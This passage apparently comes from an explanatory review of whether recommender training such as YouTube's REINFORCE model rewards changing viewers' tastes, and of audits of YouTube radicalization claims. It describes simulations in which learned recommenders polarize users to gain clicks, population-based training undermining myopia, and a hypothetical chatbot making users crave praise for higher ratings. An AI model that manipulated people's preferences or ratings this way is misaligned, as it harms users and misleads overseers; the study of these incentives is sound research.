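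If a policy happens to shift viewers' tastes in a way that increases its returns, training will reinforce that behaviour. With billions of viewers, even an influence too weak to notice in any one person could increase total returns. The company's measurements wouldn't reveal the influence either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still appear to perform well as long as that person stayed engaged.

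For this to have happened at YouTube, five claims have to be true:

1. Recommendations change what viewers want.
2. Training rewards viewing that comes later.
3. The credit for that viewing reaches the recommendations that caused the change.
4. Some changes in taste increase viewing by more than serving existing tastes does.
5. Training found the recommendations that produce those changes.

The published design directly confirms only that training rewards later viewing, and it does so for just 4 to 10 hours.

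### Testing the argument against the design

Chen and colleagues write that viewers' preferences shift all the time, and their formal model allows each recommendation to affect the viewer's next state. But they don't measure whether recommendations cause lasting changes in taste.

The system isn't trained to forecast how a recommendation would change the viewer's state, so it doesn't plan how a viewer will change over time. That alone doesn't rule out steering viewers' tastes, since REINFORCE can make a rewarded sequence of choices more likely without forecasting its effects.

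Suppose a woman watches 20 minutes a day of videos that suit her present tastes. If the system recommends chess instead, she watches only 15 minutes a day for a month, but then comes to love chess and watches 30. The chess recommendations reduce her viewing by 150 minutes in the first month and increase it by 10 minutes a day after that. The gain makes up for the loss by day 45, and after a year she has watched 3,200 minutes more than she otherwise would have.

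A system with a ten-hour window wouldn't learn this strategy. On each day of the first month, chess would lead to five fewer minutes of viewing within the window, so training would push the policy away from chess. If she became a devotee anyway, the extra viewing would count in favour of the chess videos recommended that evening, not the ones from a month before, so training would teach the policy to serve her new taste but not to create it.

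Even within the window, the system credits a planned sequence of recommendations imperfectly, because it scores the first one as if older recommenders would choose the rest.

Training that counts only a short window of viewing could still change a viewer's tastes if each step towards the change increases viewing on the same evening. If each chess video makes the woman want another one straight away, training will favour chess because it increases that evening's viewing. Months of such evenings might change her tastes permanently, even though the objective rewarded only the extra viewing each evening.

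None of YouTube's published experiments measures whether changing viewers' tastes increases the recommender's reward. In the 2021 experiments on user exploration, rewarding the REINFORCE model for new topics made viewers return more often, but they may have been finding things they would have liked anyway.

Munger argues that the demand for political videos already existed and that the algorithm efficiently matches it with supply. He adds that people met unfamiliar ideas through other people's recommendations long before YouTube. He accepts that the algorithm accelerates some trends and that creators help to shape demand. If he is right, most of the gain comes from giving people what they already want rather than from changing their tastes. But he bases his argument on how people use YouTube and doesn't measure their tastes. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured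 how much undesirable influence recommenders have on preferences in practice.

**Whether training found ways to change tastes**

Suppose each video the REINFORCE model nominates has a 20% chance of getting past the ranker and being watched. If changing a viewer's tastes required five particular videos in order, the viewer would watch the full sequence about once in 3,000 attempts.

A general push towards chess is more robust, because any of several hundred videos could work. But if the woman isn't interested in chess yet, the ranker will probably predict a poor response and leave most chess videos off the page. Other generators will keep nominating her usual topics. The REINFORCE model gets no reward for videos she doesn't watch, so it has little data on how a month of chess videos would affect her.

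These obstacles apply less to SlateQ, which YouTube tested in the ranker itself and which could count engagement across several days. But the test lasted three weeks, and the published results don't include how viewers' interests changed.

The design therefore makes it unlikely that REINFORCE learned strategies for changing people's tastes slowly. It does less to rule out influences that take effect within an evening and repeat night after night.

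### Discovery, preference shift and manipulation

If a viewer goes from watching no chess videos a month to forty, her click records could be identical under two different explanations. She may have *discovered* an interest she already had, because she would have enjoyed chess from the start if anyone had shown it to her. Or she may have been indifferent at first and come to love it after months of exposure, which is a *preference shift*.

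To tell whether viewers are discovering an existing interest or developing a new one, YouTube could show chess videos to a random group of similar viewers who haven't had much exposure to them. If they enjoy the first video about as much as the fortieth, they are probably discovering an existing interest. If they don't enjoy the early videos but their enjoyment grows with exposure, that suggests their tastes are changing, though they may also just be learning enough about chess to follow the videos.

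A recommender can change viewers' preferences without manipulating them. Good teachers change what their students like, and most students are grateful. Manipulation usually implies influence that bypasses a person's judgment, or works in a way they would object to if they understood it. For example, a recommender might favour alarming news because anxious people keep checking for updates. For a program without intentions, it also matters whether the program selects videos because of how they change the viewer.

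Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise test for whether a system makes recommendations because they change people's preferences. They imagine running the same training in a world where recommendations have no effect on people's later preferences. If the resulting policy would ever make a different recommendation from the real one, the real policy "exploits" what they call user tampering. For tampering to be "learnable", the system need only be able to influence preferences and earn more reward by doing so.

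This test would also flag some harmless behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and in their simulation a preference is the probability of clicking. A policy that recommends one chess lecture because people who try it click on more chess later would count as exploiting user tampering, even if those people had only discovered something they enjoy.

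Chen's contrast between a different state and familiar content is at least as consistent with viewers discovering new content as with their preferences changing. Nothing in the quoted remark implies manipulation.

### A simulation of political news

Because nobody can train YouTube's recommender on viewers who are unaffected by videos, researchers have built small simulations in which they control how preferences change.

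Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strong left to strong right. The strong left user initially clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this polarization rule on studies in which a lot of exposure to opposing views on social media polarized people, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

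The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning. The learned policy first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and used their responses to identify what type of user they were. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. This polarized them, so the policy could then get more clicks by recommending left-wing articles. This strategy is called user tampering, and the policy used it on every user except the centrist.

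The arithmetic shows why this pays. Recommending only left-wing articles to the strong left user would earn an average of $30 \cdot 0.4 = 12$ clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's left-wing click rate to the maximum. The total is then

$$8 \cdot 0.1 + 22 \cdot 0.75 = 17.3$$

Recommending the right-wing articles loses 2.4 clicks, and each later left-wing article gains 0.35, so the strategy makes up the loss by the 15th recommendation. A recommender that counted only the next click would never choose this strategy.

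Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. Larger systems use neural networks, which might settle on a decent policy without tampering, even if tampering would bring more reward. The experiment therefore shows what an ideal learner would do in this world, but not whether a system like YouTube's, with millions of videos and only logged data, would find the same strategy.

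### Comparing a myopic recommender with reinforcement learning

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose taste is a direction on a circle, like a compass heading. An item gives a user more value the closer its direction is to the user's taste, and negative value if it points the other way. All the users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes are near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, choose less randomly, which makes them easier to keep engaged.

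In Carroll and colleagues' model, users' tastes shift because people adapt to what they expect to see, an idea from economic theory. At each of ten steps, users weigh keeping their current taste against adopting one that the expected content would satisfy better.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over the whole sequence of recommendations. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

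| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender by moving users to one part of the circle, where they chose items that had roughly no value by their original tastes. The myopic recommender also moved users in that direction, but much less.

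The last two rows add a penalty for items that suit the user's new tastes but wouldn't have suited the initial tastes or those formed under random recommendations. With the penalty, the reinforcement-learning recommender kept users' tastes much closer to both. Engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but it would probably be significant for a company funded by advertising.

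The two baselines are also debatable. A recommender that tried to preserve people's initial tastes would work against someone who is happy to have taken up chess. Random recommendations also change tastes, and in this simulation they shifted users in roughly the opposite direction to the other recommenders. Carroll and colleagues treat random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They suggest that a system flag large departures from the baselines for investigation rather than assume they are harmful.

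Real companies can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from simulated logs of what users saw and chose. The network overestimated the unpenalized system's combined score on the three measures (8.91, when the true figure was 6.33), but still ranked that system well below the penalized one. A company could in principle use such a network to check a new recommender before launching it, if it has a good model of how people choose.

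Both simulations are open to the objection that the researchers built in the effect they were looking for. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to change preferences. Both simulations assume that recommendations change tastes and that some of these changes increase the recommender's reward. Those changes are also easy to find because the recommender has few options, with three sources in one simulation and six mixtures of content in the other.

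The simulations show that if those assumptions hold, ordinary training can find a strategy of changing people that nobody programmed. They don't help much in estimating how likely this is on YouTube, because that depends on how real viewers change, and the researchers had to invent how their simulated viewers change.

### How a myopic system can shift tastes

The myopic recommender in that simulation also changed its users' tastes, although it optimized only for their next choice.

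Suppose a viewer clicks 30% of the comedy videos she is shown and 28% of the cooking videos. Watching either topic makes her like it more, but her click rate can rise only to 40% for comedy, compared with 60% for cooking. A myopic recommender mostly shows her comedy because she is slightly more likely to click it now. Her click rate for comedy rises, and the next model trains on logs that show this higher rate and contain little cooking. She ends up clicking 40% of comedy videos and still only 28% of cooking videos.

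A recommender with a long enough horizon could learn to accept a small early loss of clicks and turn a viewer into a cooking enthusiast who clicks 60% of the time. A myopic recommender also changes her tastes, but it strengthens whichever taste was slightly ahead at the start, whereas the long-horizon one can steer her towards the taste that produces the most clicks.

Setting the discount factor to zero therefore removes the system's reward for steering viewers but doesn't stop their tastes from changing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make the same distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users' interests or driving some users away. They often prefer removing the incentive to requiring a system to preserve people's preferences,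 because they think people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

They also found that it is surprisingly hard to keep a system myopic. In one test, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move and scores as follows:

| Previous move | Score for defecting now | Score for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

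Defecting always adds half a point to the current round but takes a full point from the next. A program that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic program, which maximizes only its immediate reward, should still defect. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means the program gives up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero passed the test, but it often failed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from its immediate score, but those that happened to cooperate had better circumstances, so they scored well and survived.

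Without any such selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero still failed in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its data on cooperation came from rounds that followed cooperation, where scores were higher. This made cooperation look better for a single round than it was.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender that predicts which article each user will click. They designed the simulation so that showing an article on a topic raises users' interest in that topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner but changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection shifted interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

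YouTube's engineers do something similar by hand when they test several versions of a recommender and launch the one with the best results. If one version gradually makes its users easier to engage, its test results will improve, even if it was trained only to get the next click. This selection can therefore favor effects beyond the model's own horizon, but much more weakly than in the simulation, because engineers compare few versions at a time and many tests last only days or weeks.

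One remedy is to keep moving each learner to a different environment, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it caused. Krueger and colleagues found that this "context swapping" largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. YouTube could try it by reassigning test users to a different version of the recommender every day, but engineers would then be unable to measure the long-term benefits of a good recommender.

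### Training AI on people's reactions

The same incentive can arise in other AI systems that learn from people's reactions. Engineers often use human ratings to teach a system behaviour that is hard to write as a formula. Krueger and colleagues warn that such a system could get better ratings by changing the raters' preferences. For example, a chatbot trained on its users' approval could learn to make them crave praise more, if people who crave praise rate its answers more highly.

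Such a system doesn't need to represent who is judging it or what they believe. It can come to recommend chess videos more often simply because more viewing followed them in the logs. To deceive its engineers deliberately, a system would have to represent what they believe and choose its behaviour because it leads them to a false belief. Nothing in the published REINFORCE design does this. The network represents a viewer's history and the videos, and it has no input about the engineers or their tests.

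Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that a recommender can change its users without tampering with its reward calculation. The program still counts real clicks correctly, but the people clicking have changed. Some proposed defences against reward tampering don't work here because they require the system's observations to be independent of users' hidden preferences, and a recommender has to learn from users' choices, which depend on those preferences.

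Another proposed defence would score recommendations by a model of each person's earlier preferences, so the system would get no reward for changing those preferences. But if someone became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep treating them as uninterested. To fix this, engineers would have to separate changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway, which Carroll and colleagues try to do with random recommendations.

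Engineers could miss a harmful influence even if nothing is hidden from them. If a recommender made people easier to engage, an ordinary A/B test would show higher watch time, and the engineers would have good reason to launch it.

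## Does YouTube lead viewers to extreme videos?

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube's recommender "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that it promoted more and more extreme videos because they kept people watching. In her examples, which *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarizes, YouTube followed videos of Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign with ones featuring white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and videos of Bernie Sanders with claims that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks.

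Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender, became another prominent critic. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) cites a former employee who said that the system promoted problematic videos because they were more engaging, and that the company rejected internal attempts to fix this. YouTube disputes the charge and says that borderline content "gets most of its views from other platforms that link to YouTube".

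The charge combines four claims, which need different evidence:

1. YouTube recommends extreme videos to at least some viewers.
2. Its recommendations are more extreme than what those viewers would choose for themselves.
3. Recommendations become more extreme the longer someone follows them.
4. Ordinary viewers, who weren't looking for extreme videos, click on them.

If a man watches a white-nationalist channel every evening, YouTube will probably recommend more of its videos to him. Those videos are extreme, but they may be no more extreme than the ones he would have searched for, and a neighbour who watches cooking videos may never see them.

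Tufekci's examples are evidence that YouTube recommended such videos, and perhaps that its recommendations escalated. They can't show how often this happened or how many people clicked. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* that you can find an example of almost any behaviour on a platform with almost two billion users.

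### Demoting borderline videos

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline content less. These videos don't break its rules, so it left them on the site, where people could still reach them through subscriptions, searches and links. YouTube later said that recommendations of such videos produced 50% less watch time than before. It also gave a figure of 70% for the fall in US watch time from "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of channels that the viewer doesn't subscribe to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, note that nobody had independently checked these claims against viewers' behaviour. (The first author is Annie Chen, not Minmin Chen of the REINFORCE papers.)

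The 70% fall applies only to borderline videos that people reach through recommendations from channels they don't subscribe to. Suppose people watch 100 hours of borderline videos, 30 of them through such recommendations. A 70% fall in those 30 hours removes 21 hours, or 21% of the total.

If viewing of borderline videos from these recommendations did fall by 70%, it had previously been more than three times as high. YouTube's engineers reduced it by changing the recommender, so at least some of the earlier viewing depended on how the recommender worked, which also supports the critics on that point.

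The date of a study's data therefore matters. Even if an audit from 2020 or later finds that YouTube rarely recommends extreme videos to newcomers, the system that Tufekci criticized may have behaved differently.

### Following the comments

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for a pipeline from mild channels to extreme ones. They sorted 281 channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" (85 channels) discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" (112) flirts with white-supremacist ideas but denies holding them. The "Alt-right" (84) supports ideas such as a white ethnostate, and only this group counts as extreme. The researchers added 68 ordinary media channels for comparison.

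"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" used 72 million comments as a stand-in for individual viewing histories, which weren't available. The study tracked people who had commented only on videos from the two milder groups, the Intellectual Dark Web and the Alt-lite, to see whether they later commented on Alt-right videos. Among those who started in 2017, about 12% later commented on at least one Alt-right video, compared with under 5% of people who had commented only on the media channels.

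These percentages cover only the people whom the researchers could still track in the later year. Of the 1.25 million people in the original 2017 group, somewhat more than 60,000, or about 5%, later commented on an Alt-right video. Roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder groups.

This is good evidence that some people moved from milder channels to extreme ones. It doesn't measure the net movement, because everyone in the sample started with no Alt-right comments, so the count leaves out anyone who went from the Alt-right back to milder channels. The comments also don't record how people found the videos. They might have clicked a recommendation, followed a link from a forum, or looked up a guest they had seen on a milder channel. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work gives little insight into why people moved.

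To examine the recommender itself, the researchers collected recommendations between May and July 2019 and mapped which channels led to which. They then simulated a visitor who takes five random steps through the map. About 4% of walks starting from an Alt-lite channel reached an Alt-right channel when they followed the lists of related channels on channel pages, compared with about 0.05% when they followed the recommendations on video pages.

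Even the 0.05% may be too high. More than three quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the researchers' list, and the simulated visitor wasn't allowed to follow them. A real visitor could have gone to a cooking channel at any step, or to an extreme channel that the researchers had missed.

### The dispute over logged-out visitors

In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev also studied recommendation links. They put 816 channels on a left-to-right scale, added more specific labels such as "Conspiracy" or "White Identitarian", and collected the recommendations YouTube gave to visitors with no viewing history. They found that the recommender tended to favour mainstream media over radical or fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026).

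Haroon and colleagues emphasize a different result from the same study, that 16% of the paths through the recommendations led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Both results can be true, because a recommender can send most of its traffic towards mainstream news and still lead some people to extreme channels.

The main dispute is over whether visitors with no watch history are a fair test, since a regular viewer's recommendations depend on what they have watched. Haroon and colleagues argue that studies that leave out personalization probably underestimate the problem. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, whose visitors also had no history, concede that personalization could give "a completely different picture".

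The objection is strong for viewers who already watch a lot of political videos, but a test without personalization might overstate how many political videos YouTube recommends to others. Someone with a long history of cooking videos, for example, will probably get fewer political recommendations than an anonymous visitor who opens a political video.

Ledwich and Zaitsev later worked with Anton Laukemper to repeat their study using personalized accounts. They found moderate filter bubbles, in which people mostly get recommendations that match what they already watch. Personalization was stronger on the homepage than in the videos YouTube suggested next.

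### A hundred thousand automated viewers

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) is the largest audit of personalized recommendations. The researchers ran 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate viewers. Each one watched 100 political videos from one part of the spectrum, for 30 seconds each. The researchers recorded its homepage, then started it on a random political video and had it follow the top "up next" recommendation for up to 20 steps.

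To decide where a video falls on the spectrum, they looked at who shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts ($L$) and right-wing accounts ($R$) those people followed, and computed

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

If the people who shared a video followed 17 right-wing accounts and 3 left-wing ones, its slant is $(17 - 3)/(17 + 3) = 0.7$. A slant of 0.6 or more counts as "very right", and a slant below −0.6 counts as "very left".

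The homepage largely matched each bot's viewing history. The top recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for bots trained on very-right videos, and very left 58% of the time for bots trained on very-left videos. So YouTube recommends strongly partisan videos to people who watch them. This doesn't show that it recommends more of them than such people would choose, because the bots had watched nothing else.

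The recommendations hardly became more extreme over 20 steps. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right bots watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and on the left it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. In an earlier version of the paper, Haroon and colleagues reported similar shifts, of 0.05 and 0.06, and described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". In the published version, they say they found no meaningful increase in extremity.

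Very-right bots did get 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start. But the trails started from random videos. In the earlier version, those were spread evenly across five categories, so about 20% were very right, and a 37% increase would bring that to about 27%. A recommender that only matched each bot's history would produce such a rise, because the starting video was the only one on the trail chosen without regard to that history. The increase was also larger after one step, at 70%, than after 20 steps.

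**Channels labelled as problematic**

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as politically problematic. These made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and declined after that. Over the whole recommendation trail, 36.1% of all bots and 32% of those trained on centrist videos encountered at least one of these channels.

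Even when only a small share of recommendations are problematic, many viewers can encounter one because each viewer may follow many recommendations. For instance, if every recommendation had an independent 2% chance of being problematic, about a third of viewers would see at least one problematic video after following 20 recommendations.

But the list is very broad. It includes white-nationalist and QAnon channels, but also ones labelled "Socialist" or "Religious Conservative", and the whole Intellectual Dark Web, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used as their mildest group. A bot that was shown one interview with Jordan Peterson counts among the 36.1%, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many people would see something most of us would call extreme.

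The bots also behaved very differently from people. They watched only politics, left every training video after 30 seconds and accepted every suggestion. Haroon and colleagues note that they had no data on what real users click. Their audit can test whether YouTube recommends extreme videos and whether the recommendations escalate, but not whether ordinary viewers follow those recommendations.

Audits also disagree about whether YouTube favours the left or the right. In the study by Haroon and colleagues, centrist bots and bots with an even mixture of left and right in their history got more right-wing than left-wing videos on their homepages. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots and reached the opposite conclusion. Each of those bots had its own Google account, while the 100,000 bots in Haroon and colleagues' study were logged out and YouTube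 could recognize them only by their cookies. The two studies also measured political leaning in different ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

### Four years of browsing records

Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied real viewers, which avoided the problem of unrealistic ones. Their data came from a panel run by Nielsen, a company that measures audiences, and covered 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Unlike most of the evidence, the data include the years before YouTube demoted borderline content. They used earlier researchers' labels for 974 political channels, and their far-right category includes the Alt-right.

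Only about 0.05% of the panel belonged to the group whose news viewing was mostly far-right, and that share fell slightly after a peak at the end of 2016. But the share of all watch time spent on far-right videos grew from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, so a stable audience was watching more. Although these percentages are small, about 335,000 Americans watched some far-right content in an average month.

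On average, people didn't move towards more extreme videos within a single sitting. The far-right audience also visited far-right sites elsewhere on the web, which suggests that their interest in such material extended beyond YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences, and that only a fraction of far-right views could plausibly have come from recommendations.

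According to Haroon and colleagues, who cite the browsing study, about 40% of views of extreme videos came from the homepage (8.5%) or from recommendations on other videos (31.8%). The records don't show whether the recommendations made a difference, since viewers who clicked on one might otherwise have searched for the same video.

The panel data record only the videos people watched, not the others YouTube offered them. If the recommender had filled someone's page with extreme videos and they ignored them all, the records would look the same as if it had offered none. A flat average over single sittings could also hide slow changes over months, or large changes in a few people.

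The most extreme channels are the hardest to study because YouTube has removed some of them. About a fifth of the videos in the data were no longer available, including everything from Infowars, the conspiracy site. The researchers used a statistical model to guess these videos' labels from what people watched before and after them. They labeled a video only when the guess was fairly certain, so their totals are lower bounds.

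### What YouTube showed and what people clicked

Between July and December 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension save the YouTube pages they visited, including the recommendations on those pages. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong racial or gender resentment, and weighted the results to resemble the US population.

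The study's 290 "extremist" channels include those of white supremacists such as David Duke. Its 322 "alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative category is broader, and Joe Rogan's channel alone accounts for more than a fifth of the time people spent watching alternative channels.

During the study, 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Most of them watched very little, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views of these channels came from people who already subscribed to them or to similar ones.

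YouTube recommended extremist videos mainly to people who were already watching them. When someone watched an extremist video, 41.1% of the recommendations beside it were also for extremist channels. Recommendations for extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream news and ordinary videos, which made up 97% of views.

People watching extremist videos also favored alternative and extremist channels when choosing among YouTube's recommendations. These channels made up 54.3% of the recommendations they saw but 73.8% of the ones they clicked.

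To find out how often an ordinary viewer goes down a "rabbit hole", Chen, Nyhan and colleagues defined it by four conditions and applied them one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel is of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
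| They don't subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They don't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel rather than an alternative one. That is about a dozen people, so the estimate is rough. Longer sessions also did not lead to more alternative or extremist videos.

This is the most direct evidence on whether ordinary viewers follow recommendations to extreme videos, and it suggests that in late 2020 they seldom did. But the definition is strict. If a recommendation introduces someone to an extremist channel and they subscribe that night, only the first visit counts, even if they watch the channel every day for three months. The researchers call their result a lower bound. They also warn that the most susceptible people might have been radicalized before 2019 and would therefore appear in the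 data as loyal subscribers.

Most participants had answered survey questions about race and gender in 2018, two years before the browsing data was collected. Those with the most hostile views of women spent far more time on alternative and extremist channels in 2020. Their attitudes therefore came before the viewing that the researchers recorded, but some of them might have picked up those attitudes from YouTube earlier, for example in 2016.

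The same data can be used to check YouTube's defence that most views of borderline content come from other platforms. Visits from outside YouTube accounted for 52.4% of views of alternative channels and 46.6% of views of extremist ones, which roughly matches the company's statement. But the figure for ordinary videos was 41.1%, so extreme videos depend on outside links only a little more than other videos do. The outside sources did differ, with about 9% of extremist views following a visit to a fringe social media site such as Gab or 4chan.

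### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Researchers cannot tell from browsing records or ordinary bots alone whether YouTube's recommendations are more extreme than what the same person would otherwise watch, because browsing records mix the viewer's choices with the recommender's influence and ordinary bots make no choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods to answer that question.

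They took the viewing histories of real people from Nielsen's panel between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, they set up four bots with Google accounts, and all four watched the person's first 60 videos in order. At that point YouTube had no reason to treat the bots differently. For the next 60 videos, one bot kept copying the person. The other three stopped copying and followed simple rules:

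- always watch the top "up next" video
- pick at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar
- pick at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage

All four bots start with the same history, so a later difference in what they watch comes from the difference between the person's choices and the rule. Each channel has a partisanship score, with 0 in the middle and positive scores on the right. The researchers define the viewer's "preference" as

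$$y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{user}} - y^{\text{bot}}$$

where $y^{\text{user}}$ is the score of what the real person watched and $y^{\text{bot}}$ is the score of what a rule-following bot watched. Suppose a man's second 60 videos have an average score of 0.20. If the up-next bot averages 0.12, he chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have given him, by 0.08. If the bot averages 0.25 instead, the recommender was pulling towards the extreme and he was resisting it.

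The experiment used histories from 125 "focal users", 32 of them centrist and 93 with a lot of far-right viewing. Viewers of the second kind made up only about 1% of the histories, so the researchers included all 17 of the heaviest far-right histories they had.

On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the people did. The gap was small for centrists and larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap with the up-next bot starts at 0.029, and each far-right video among the first 60 adds about 0.003. Twenty such videos would bring the gap to about 0.09, which is substantial given that scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap didn't change noticeably over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of escalation.

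Hosseinmardi and colleagues found much the same result for far-left viewers, and also when the accounts with the heaviest far-right histories subscribed to their three most visited channels.

They also tested whether the recommender overreacts to a burst of interest, a possibility the browsing study had left open. People who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them afterwards. If the recommender were causing this by overreacting, the bots should also have gone on to watch more partisan videos. Instead, the gap between people and bots widened after bursts of three or four far-right videos, which suggests that the viewers' interests had changed and the recommender was lagging behind.

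**How quickly the recommender forgets**

In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer and then switched to copying a centrist. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones. On the homepage a few were still appearing after 90, and a longer far-right history made them fade more slowly. A viewer who loses interest in far-right politics will therefore keep seeing it on the homepage for a while, even without clicking on it. (The "Not interested" button worked the other way round in the tests by Liu and colleagues, clearing the homepage but not the sidebar.)

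**What the comparison leaves out**

The bots provide the best evidence on whether YouTube's recommendations are more extreme than viewers' own choices, and that evidence suggests that by 2023 the recommendations were usually milder. But the comparison is with what people watched on YouTube itself, so some of the videos in a far-right viewer's history may have been recommendations that he accepted.

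Suppose the sidebar offers a man nine moderate videos and one far-right video, and he always picks the far-right one. A bot that picks at random will usually watch something moderate, so researchers comparing the two will attribute the difference to his preferences. They are right that he makes the choice, but without the recommender he might not have known that the far-right video existed, and might have watched something milder. To test that, they would need to compare him with a similar person who gets no recommendations.

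The experiment also can't show how the viewer came to have a far-right history, since every bot begins with that history.

Some practical compromises may also have affected the results. The bots replayed several months of viewing in two or three days, and they ran in early 2023, after the original viewing took place. The scores apply to whole channels, so they don't reflect differences between videos on the same channel. The panel covers only desktop computers, and people may watch different things on their phones.

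Bot experiments also gave different results for the homepage. In their counterfactual experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found it more moderate than the sidebar, while Haroon and colleagues found that it matched a viewer's politics most closely. The way the bots were trained probably explains much of the difference. A homepage reflects all of someone's interests, and Haroon and colleagues trained their sock puppets only on political videos, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the histories of real people who also watched other things. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also report that, in their own tests, recommendations related differently to viewing history when accounts were logged out, so the two groups of bots may have received different kinds of personalization.

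### The system before 2019

Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions about the recommender to the period after 2019. Testing whether it pushed people towards extreme videos before then would require recreating YouTube as it was, which they consider impossible. The same limit applies to the 2020 browser study and the sock-puppet research.

Comments from the earlier years show people moving to extreme channels, but not why they moved. The Nielsen panel from those years shows no drift within a sitting, though it didn't record what YouTube recommended. Together they make it unlikely that the old recommender was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into regular watchers of far-right videos, because the far-right audience stayed small and didn't grow. They don't show whether it led thousands of people there who would never have gone looking. YouTube's logs from those years might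 settle this if the company still has them, since its engineers could see which recommendations people saw and clicked.

### Shorts and recent audits

There is less evidence about the current system. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi, Chen, Nyhan and their colleagues collected their browsing, comment and link data before YouTube launched Shorts in the United States in 2021. The later bot experiments followed recommendations on the homepage and in the sidebar. Shorts play one after another in a feed, so viewers don't have to pick each video from a list. Viewers' choices explain much of the earlier findings, so those findings may not apply to a feed where viewers choose less.

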